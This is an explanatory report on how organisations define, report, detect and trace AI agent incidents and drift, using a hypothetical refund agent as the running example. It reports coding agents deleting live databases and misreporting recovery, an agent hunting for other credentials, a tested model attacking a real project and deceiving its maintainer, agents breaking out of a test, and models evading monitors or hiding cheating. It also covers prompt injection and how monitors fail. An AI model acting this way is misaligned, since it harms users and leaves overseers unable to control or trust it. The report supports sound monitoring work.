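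NIST may separate attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes a working definition for each. An attack counts as an incident as soon as it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system's security, whereas misuse or malfunction counts only if it causes harm. Suppose the refund agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message and is about to pay out $150 too much when another check stops it. NIST could call this an incident because somebody attacked the agent. If the agent had made the same mistake without being attacked, it would not be an incident, because the check prevented the harm.

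### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to six events. The entries are judgements, since no authority has ruled on most of these cases.

| Event | OECD | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion, 2025 | Incident | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| PocketOS database deletion, 2026 | Incident, perhaps serious | Possible | No | Yes |
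| Harmful command blocked before it ran | Hazard | No | No | Possible, as a near harm |
| Wrong refund reversed within an hour | Incident, if the money had moved | No | No | Unlikely |
| Ten thousand refunds, each $1 too high | Incident | Unlikely | No | Possible, if it became public |
| UK test against a real project, 2026 | Hazard | No | No | Possible, as a near harm |

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was testing it when it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it. The deletion did some harm, so it was an incident, but anyone who rated its severity that afternoon would have rated it much too high. The retailer should likewise expect to revise its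 estimate of an incident's cost for weeks.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, according to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent working on a problem in a test environment found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database, along with the backups stored beside it. The hosting company later recovered the data, but in the meantime rental businesses that had never used the agent had to serve customers without records of their recent bookings. The EU AI Act sets no threshold for "serious harm to property", so it is unclear whether this loss qualifies.

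A blocked command is a near miss only if it would have done harm. If a permission rule stops an agent from deleting a live database, that is a near miss. Blocking the deletion of a scratch copy that an engineer wanted gone is a false alarm, although the log entry may differ only in the database's name.

Whether a reversed refund is an incident or a near miss depends on when the money moved. Suppose the agent refunds $140 for a $40 kettle and staff reverse the payment 50 minutes later. If the payment was still in a queue, this was a near miss. If the customer already had the money, it was an incident, because the harm occurred before staff repaired it. The retailer should then record a loss of $100 and a recovery of $100 rather than a loss of zero, because the next customer might spend the money before staff can recover it.

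Ten thousand refunds that are each a dollar too high could count as one incident or ten thousand. In a month of 100,000 runs, the retailer could report one $10,000 incident per 100,000 runs or one $1 incident per ten runs, and the expected loss would be ten cents per run either way. But if the fault lasts two months and costs $20,000, an insurer whose policy has a $10,000 deductible per incident pays $10,000 if it treats the fault as one incident and nothing if it treats each refund separately. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider specifying in the policy when many losses count as one. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows the refunds to count as a single incident, and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. It makes sense for the retailer to log one fault along with the number of refunds affected.

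In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted. That makes the event a hazard by the OECD's definition, although deceiving a volunteer and wasting their time is arguably a small harm. California's deception clause does not cover the event because the model deceived an outsider, not its developer. The clause also excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit" it.

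An insurer that counts incidents per run of ordinary use would exclude the UK test. It would still want to know about the test, because many of its policyholders' agents may use the same model.

### Assigning cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors, such as the training data, training method, standing instructions and software around the model, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are specific to the task and its surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a badly documented tool, excessive permissions or hidden instructions in an email. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observes, understands,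 decides or acts. The term refers to faults visible in the agent's behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind.

Suppose the records of the $50,000 refund show that the supervisor approved $500.00 and the agent sent the number 50000. The agent may have meant to send 500.00 and left out the decimal point, which would be an error of action. Or it may have assumed that the payment tool counted in cents, so that 50000 meant $500, which would be an error of understanding. If the tool's documentation didn't specify the unit, the documentation would be a contextual factor. Either way, a system factor contributed, because the surrounding software did not compare the amount sent with the amount approved.

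To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs the arguments passed to the tool, the tool's documentation as it stood that day and any reasoning the model wrote before acting. That reasoning is useful but not conclusive, since Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it does not always match how a model reached its answer. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even less reliable, as Lemkin's experience shows.

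Rerunning the event can provide better evidence. The retailer could replay the same conversation 1,000 times with the same model version and settings. If 40 replays send 50000, and only two do so when the test is repeated after an engineer adds "amount in dollars" to the documentation, the missing unit contributed to the error. The UK institute replayed its scenario in this way and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. These results suggest a problem with the model's decision-making rather than a simple failure to understand the situation. The open internet connection was a contextual factor, and training probably mattered too, since newer Claude models attacked less often.

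Investigators without access to logs can often establish only part of what went wrong. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues established from public information that the software around the model had not filtered the email. They could not tell whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. They say investigators would need activity logs, reasoning traces and Microsoft's record of changes to find the cause and judge whether the fix was adequate.

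The retailer should not count on its model provider to have kept the evidence. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

Incident forms can also leave out evidence. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field asks how the AI system is related to the incident, with options such as direct cause, contributing factor, human error and failure to act, which would fit an agent that ignored a valid refund request. But the system's name and version are optional. Ezell and colleagues consider the exact version necessary for reconstructing incidents and for grouping those from the same system, so a form that meets the OECD's requirements could still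 be of little use to an engineer.

Their scheme helps investigators find things to fix, but it does not determine how much blame each party bears. At PocketOS, the token's excessive permissions, its storage in a readable file and the agent's decision to use it all contributed to the loss, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. Contracts and courts determine who pays. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims.

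### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Most of the reporting duties fall on companies that build AI systems or models. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Separate EU deadlines apply to general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

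| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
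| California, frontier models | The model's developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police |

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Older guides and the Commission's notice about its draft guidance still give August 2026.

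Once the duty applies, the 15 days start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If a specialist firm built the retailer's credit-scoring agent, the firm's 15 days could start when the retailer's staff notice the problem. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to inform the provider immediately. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers may want to correct the faulty instructions at once, so the firm should plan how to stop the agent and preserve a copy of it instead.

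*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the research institute AEI, reports that New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting incident reporting laws for frontier AI. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

These laws can miss serious events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends that governments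 make near misses reportable, include events during training and testing, and specify which data developers must preserve. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

GovAI's changes would still concern frontier model developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that agents and openly available models also need independent incident reporting. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

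A retailer whose agent only issues refunds probably has no duty to report under any of these AI laws, even if the agent sends out $50,000 by mistake. Other laws may still apply. For example, if an agent or an employee emails European customers' payment details to a stranger, EU data protection law generally gives the retailer 72 hours from discovery to notify the data protection authority.

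## Signals and detectors for incidents

The retailer may not discover such a disclosure until months after the email went out. To find incidents sooner, it needs signals and detectors. A signal is a quantity computed from telemetry or people's reports that may indicate trouble, such as the size of a refund or the number of complaints in a day. A detector is a rule, statistical test or model that turns signals into alerts. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful actions it fails to flag.

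### What the signals observe

| Signals | Examples at the retailer | Usual delay | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Errors, repeated calls, tokens used | Seconds | Harmful runs that finish normally |
| Actions | A large refund, a credential the agent has never used, a refused permission | None, if software checks the request before the tool runs | Permitted actions with the wrong details; failures to act |
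| Content | Card numbers in an email, hidden instructions in a customer's message | Seconds, if software scans the text as it passes | Leaks in ordinary words |
| People | Interruptions, supervisors' rejections, complaints | Seconds to weeks | Mistakes that nobody notices or that favour the customer |
| Outcomes | Reversed refunds, chargebacks, mismatches with the bank's records | A day to several months | Harm that moves no money |

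Operational signals are best at detecting agents that get stuck. Each model call processes the conversation again, so a run's token count rises much faster than its number of calls. If the kettle run had repeated a failed lookup until it reached 40 model calls instead of six, it would have processed 940,000 tokens instead of 39,000. A simple limit on tokens per run would have stopped it early. However, no operational signal would have distinguished the $50,000 refund from other refunds.

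Action signals can come earliest because the agent sends a request to a tool before the tool runs. At PocketOS, an alert on the first use of an unfamiliar credential could have stopped the agent before it deleted the database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log, in which an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. One refused permission means little, but several in the same run may mean the agent is trying to get around a control.

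Irreversible actions are a useful warning sign for an agent that mostly reads and drafts, but not for the refund agent, which sends money and an email in nearly every successful run. The retailer needs a narrower signal, such as the ratio of the refund to the price of the order.

Content signals depend on recognising a pattern. Payment card numbers contain a check digit calculated from the other digits, and nine out of ten random numbers fail this check. If 5,000 confirmation emails a month contain a 16-digit parcel number, a filter that looks for any 16 digits will flag all of them, while one that also tests the check digit will flag about 500. Neither filter will catch an email that reveals to a customer, in plain words, what a neighbour has bought. The usual telemetry settings leave out message text, so the filter has to check emails as they are sent.

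Signals from people depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. A drop in rejections by supervisors is therefore hard to interpret, because they may have stopped reading what they approve.

Outcome signals are the slowest but the most accurate. A chargeback is a card payment that a bank takes back from a merchant after the cardholder disputes it. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund by the agent may dispute the original purchase, so chargebacks can reveal mistakes that leave nothing unusual in the trace. The retailer can also use them to check, months later, which of its alerts were right.

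The cost of detecting a fault late depends on the fault. If an agent overpays 10,000 customers a month by a dollar each, the loss is about $333 a day, and noticing after one day instead of 45 saves roughly $14,700. If the agent issues a single mistaken refund of $50,000, a detector that takes an hour is too late to prevent the payment, although a quick call to the bank may still recover some of it.

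### Fixed rules, baselines and judges

A fixed rule, which is a condition written in advance, is enough to catch a missing decimal point in a refund request. Suppose a retailer's agent requests a refund of $50,000 on an order for which the customer paid $500.00. The software between the agent and the payment system looks up the order and rejects the request, because the rule caps a refund at the price paid, minus any earlier refunds. The check takes milliseconds, gives the same answer every time and records a reason that an auditor can verify.

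Rules fail on cases their writers did not foresee. If a customer buys a $40 kettle and a $160 lamp in one order and only the kettle breaks, a rule that caps refunds at the order total still allows a $200 refund. Rules about the wording of a command are also easy to get around, even by accident, because an agent can write the same command into a script and run the script.

A baseline detector compares current behaviour with what is normal for the deployment. The retailer first chooses a quantity, such as the number of refunds above $200 in an hour. It then works out the usual value, which is 2% of about 139 runs an hour, or 2.8, and sets a threshold. If large refunds arrive independently of each other, an alert at six or more an hour will go off by chance about 45 times a month, and an alert at 12 or more about once in three years. But if a fault tripled the usual number of large refunds,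 the higher threshold would probably not trigger an alert in the first hour.

Normal activity varies over time (returns rise after Christmas, for example), so a sensible baseline compares each hour with the same hour in similar weeks. If the agent has overpaid since its first day, the baseline will include those overpayments, and the detector will react only when something changes. Slow changes need different tests, because a baseline that keeps updating adjusts to them.

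A judge is a language model that examines the record of a run and decides whether something has gone wrong. Software collects the relevant part of the trace, adds instructions on what counts as harmful, and sends both to the model. The model returns a verdict or a score, sometimes with reasons, and the software raises an alert if the score crosses a threshold. In the order with the kettle and the lamp, a judge could detect that the customer had complained only about the kettle, even though nobody had written a rule for that case.

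Model judges cost more than rules, and their mistakes are harder to predict. The text they examine can also mislead them. For example, a customer might write that a manager has already agreed to a full refund. Rao and colleagues report that participants at the NIST workshops asked how to combine human review with model judges. When harm is rare, people who check a random sample of the runs that the judge passed will rarely find a miss. If the judge misses two harmful refunds in 100,000 runs, a sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of containing at least one of them. The retailer would learn more by planting known errors in copies of real runs and counting how many the judge catches.

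A detector can block an action only if it receives the request before the tool does and finishes before the delay becomes a nuisance. Fixed rules nearly always meet both conditions. A baseline detector can hold a single unusual refund, as banks do with unusual card payments. A test on hourly totals finds a problem only after the refunds have gone out, so it can report them and, at best, pause later ones.

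A judge can work either way. The one in Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* samples live traces, typically every ten minutes, scores them and writes the results to a log. The retailer's agent would complete about 23 runs in that time, and the monitor could not stop any of them. The monitor also requires the deployer to record the messages and instructions, so a retailer that kept OpenTelemetry's default settings would have to change those settings first.

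### Anthropic's auto mode

The best published measurements of a judge that blocks actions come from Claude Code, a programming agent. By default, it used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, an automatic check replaces most of the requests.

Many actions skip the judge because fixed rules allow them. These are calls to tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It is another language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic measured) with written instructions and more than twenty rules about what to block.

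The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. If the second stage also flags the action, the software refuses it and tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

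The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them. When engineers put this material back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When they gave it only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

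A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions before they reach the agent. It adds a warning but does not block the result.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

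An overeager action is one meant to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from the log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20, but it also let more overeager actions through.

The 17% miss rate represents nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4. It may be an average over repeated tests, but Anthropic does not explain it.

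The real miss rate may well be higher, for two reasons. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, and a detector usually does better on cases it was tuned on than on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change. The agent then tries to overwrite the shared history, and the classifier treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

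The retailer could not copy this design unchanged. In Claude Code, the user owns the work and can authorise risky steps, but a customer in a refund conversation has no authority over the shop's money. A classifier that looked for the user's consent would easily find it, so it would have to check refunds against the retailer's policy instead. The agent also gets the order's price from a tool result, and Anthropic's classifier does not receive tool results. A classifier built the same way could not compare the refund with the price, so the retailer would need a fixed rule for that.

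### How well people detect harmful actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans and published a comparison with human approval in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. For the study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

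The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 commands. The classifier blocked another 800 that a tester had approved, the testers refused only six that the classifier let through, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

Adding a person behind the classifier as a second check, as is often proposed, would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, or 943 commands in total. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed, so the two tended to fail on the same ones.

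Fatigue was part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The retailer's supervisors approve 2,000 refunds a month, or about 67 a day, so one supervisor handling a full day's refunds would pass 50 requests on every shift.

The study probably underestimates how well people do at their own jobs, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. It also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, which matters because a detector that blocks everything would score 100%. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these objections to explain fully.

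Data from ordinary use suggest that people pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. The retailer might therefore get better reviews if fixed rules cleared the easy refunds and supervisors saw perhaps ten of the others a day, each with the order's price beside the refund amount.

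Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, such as irreversible damage to a whole company. At grade 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manual-approval sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

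Researchers can also test a detector with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and those it had not.

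A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 scenarios with hidden instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the results on injected instructions. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for an outside software package tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper program steals data, but the command looks like routine preparation. Anthropic still recommends that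 people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.4% sounds precise, but what matters to the person reading the alerts is how many of them are real. That depends on the base rate, meaning how common harmful actions are to begin with. Suppose that 10 of a month's 100,000 refunds are harmful and get past the retailer's other checks, and that it runs a detector with the error rates of auto mode on every refund:

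harmful refunds caught = 10 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 8

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400

share of alerts that are real = 8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 400) ≈ 2%

The error rates come from coding agents and are only illustrative, since a detector for refunds could do much better or much worse. But when harm is rare, almost any detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If the retailer used the first stage alone, it would catch about nine harmful refunds but also get 8,500 false alarms, so only about one alert in 900 would be real.

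The uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the share of alerts that are real. That share would be about 2.2% if the true miss rate were 9%, and about 1.7% if it were 30%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.04% would raise it to 17%. The miss rate matters for estimating how often incidents happen, because a retailer that counts only the ones it catches will get too low a figure.

Whether 400 false alarms a month are acceptable depends on the cost of reviewing alerts and the losses that review prevents. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert and earns $40 an hour, checking all of them takes 34 hours and costs about $1,360, or $164 for each harmful refund caught. That is too much if the typical harmful refund loses $100, but well worth paying if even one in a hundred loses $50,000.

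The retailer can raise the share of alerts that are real by checking fewer refunds. Suppose that five of the ten harmful refunds are among the 2,000 that exceed $200. A detector that examined only those 2,000 would catch about four harmful refunds and raise eight false alarms, so a third of its alerts would be real. However, it would miss all five harmful refunds of $200 or less. The gain may be smaller in practice, because large refunds are more likely to look suspicious even when they are correct.

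The number of false alarms also depends on what the detector counts as one action. Anthropic measured its rates per tool call, and each refund run makes eight. A detector that examined every call would raise about 3,200 false alarms a month. Five of the eight calls only look something up, so an allowlist like Anthropic's would let them pass and leave about 1,200 false alarms. Checking only the call that moves the money would bring the number back to 400, but would leave the confirmation email unchecked.

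By the same arithmetic, false positives alone could explain a figure that Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by the classifier. A false positive rate of 0.4% would produce that share if a typical session contained 26 harmless actions that reached the classifier.

A false alarm does little harm in Claude Code because the agent can usually find another way to do the task. The refund agent has only one way to pay a refund, so a block makes the customer wait for a person. Participants at the NIST workshops complained that it is often unclear what an organisation plans to do when a monitor finds an anomaly. The retailer should decide in advance who reviews a held refund and how quickly, and what happens when no one is available. It might release refunds below $50 after an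 hour, since the expected loss is small, and hold larger ones until the morning.

### How laboratories monitor their own coding agents

AI companies run large numbers of coding agents on their own systems, and their published monitoring results give some idea of what detectors find in practice. At Google DeepMind, a judge reviewed a million coding-agent tasks after the fact and passed suspicious ones to people. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the flagged events came from agents that misread an instruction or were too eager to reach the user's goal, with no hostile intent. This matches the cases in Anthropic's incident log.

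Anthropic uses auto mode by default for its own work with Claude Code. In one long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors running training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

OpenAI has the widest stated coverage. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors complete runs of Astra and similar models in internal use, including the reasoning the models write before they act. It has also extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which requires significant computing power.

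The overview does not give the number of alerts from live monitoring, but it reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In that simulation, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's documentation for Sol, quoted by the security company NeuralTrust, defines a severity-3 action as one that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. In an earlier simulation, Sol took more such actions than the model before it, although OpenAI described the absolute rates as low. Astra's improvement may therefore partly reverse that earlier increase.

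A ratio without counts is hard to use. A drop by half could be chance if the number of flags fell from 20 to 10, but not if it fell from 2,000 to 1,000. An insurer would also want to know how many of the flags turned out to be real when people checked them.

Fewer flags can also mean that a monitor catches less. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure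 on the model's written reasoning raised the share of cheating that the model never mentioned from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A detector that relies on what an agent writes about its plans may therefore become less sensitive after a model update, even if the detector has not changed. The retailer's rule that compares each refund with the order price does not have this weakness, because it uses the amount in the payment request.

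## Detecting drift in an agent's behaviour

Checks on single refunds can miss an agent that is slowly getting worse. Drift is a lasting change in how an agent behaves or performs, whatever its cause. Google Cloud defines "quality drift" more narrowly, as a drop in performance caused by changes in user behaviour or external data. That definition excludes improvements and changes caused by model updates. The retailer should track improvements too, because after any lasting change its older records no longer describe how the agent behaves or performs.

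### Drift, chance and single incidents

The retailer's staff check refunds after payment and normally reverse 0.5% of them. At about 3,333 refunds a day, that is an average of 16.7 reversals a day. Even if the agent did not change, the daily count would vary by chance, falling between 9 and 25 on about 96% of days. One day with 25 reversals is therefore unremarkable, but an average of 25 a day over two weeks is strong evidence of drift.

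A single incident, unlike drift, produces a spike. If a fault causes 300 customers to be paid twice on a Tuesday, staff reverse 300 payments and the number of reversals is back to normal on Wednesday. Engineers still need to find the cause, because a fault that stays in the software is a lasting change even if it is rarely triggered.

### Four causes

| Cause | Example at the retailer | How to check |
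|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | The general name "model-x" starts to point to a newer version | Compare the exact versions in the traces |
| The deployer changes instructions or tools | An engineer shortens the refund instructions | Run the same tasks with the old instructions |
| The inputs change | More customers return gifts without a receipt | Compare results separately for each type of request |
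| People supervise differently | Staff start checking twice as many refunds | Have one reviewer check samples from both periods |

A change in inputs can make an agent appear to have got worse. Suppose that staff reverse 0.2% of the refunds an agent grants with a receipt and 2% of those it grants without one. If the share without a receipt rises from 17% to 31%, the overall reversal rate rises from 0.5% to about 0.75%, although the agent handles each kind as well as before. Inputs do shift in practice. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% between October 2025 and April 2026. If a company's coding agent failed more often that spring, the company may have been giving it harder work.

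Changes in supervision are harder to see because how often staff reverse the agent's decisions depends on the staff as well as the agent. Participants at the NIST workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", which Rao and colleagues explain as a change in users' behaviour caused by using the system.

Several causes can also overlap. In early March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. On 16 April it told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Each change affected different users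 at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it did not reverse the last change until 20 April.

### When the law changes and the agent doesn't

Suppose a new law extends the period in which customers can return opened goods from 14 days to 30. The agent's instructions still contain the 14-day limit, so it still refuses a return on day 20. This counts as drift because the agent's performance has dropped, even though its behaviour has not changed.

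If refund law changes and a retailer's agent keeps applying the old law, most monitoring would miss the mistakes. The model version and the pattern of tool calls would not change, and the agent would still pass the retailer's tests because the expected answers also follow the old law. Reversals would not rise either, since staff reverse refunds that the agent has paid, and the new mistakes are refusals to pay. Complaints would probably be the first sign of the problem.

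The retailer can deal with this by giving every expected answer a date range and revising the answers when the law changes. If the agent gets 490 of 500 test tasks right, and ten of those 490 involve returns between day 15 and day 30, the revised answers lower its score from 98% to 96% even though its output hasn't changed. Since governments usually publish laws before they take effect, the retailer could correct both the answers and the instructions in advance.

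### How often models change without notice

A deployer can quickly rule out a model update as the cause of drift if it knows when the provider changed the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only five document names that stay fixed to one version, and only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name `deepseek-chat` but moved it to newer models. Using a fixed version is safer, but the provider can still change its safety filters or how it routes requests.

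Outsiders can detect some of these changes. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for each possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) every hour for over four months and asked for one token back. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged only very large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected models with openly available weights, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

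No provider confirmed a particular change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms, and the strict threshold probably missed smaller changes. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary numbers. A move to different hardware can also trigger it, so it cannot show whether refunds got worse. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects new models from the text they write, has the same limitation and presents its method as a way to tell developers where to start looking.

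*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured behaviour directly by testing how far xAI's Grok 4 endorsed ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On Grok's website in October 2025, its scores ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. Through the API, the interface that developers use, the average stayed at 24.8. A deployer that tested only one interface could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

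*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5's behaviour through the API in August and October 2025. Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones about tenfold in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. The August figures came from an existing benchmark and the October ones from the study's own tests, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap.

Some published figures on drift come from simulations rather than deployed agents. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions in a simulation of 847 workflows. This figure is not evidence of how soon a real refund agent would change.

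### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

A replay test runs the agent on the same tasks at regular intervals and compares the results. The retailer could use copies of past conversations and a simulated payment system, so no money moves. Because the inputs are fixed and no supervisor takes part, a lasting change in the results must come from the model, the instructions, the tools or the surrounding software. Running the old instructions with the current model helps separate these causes.

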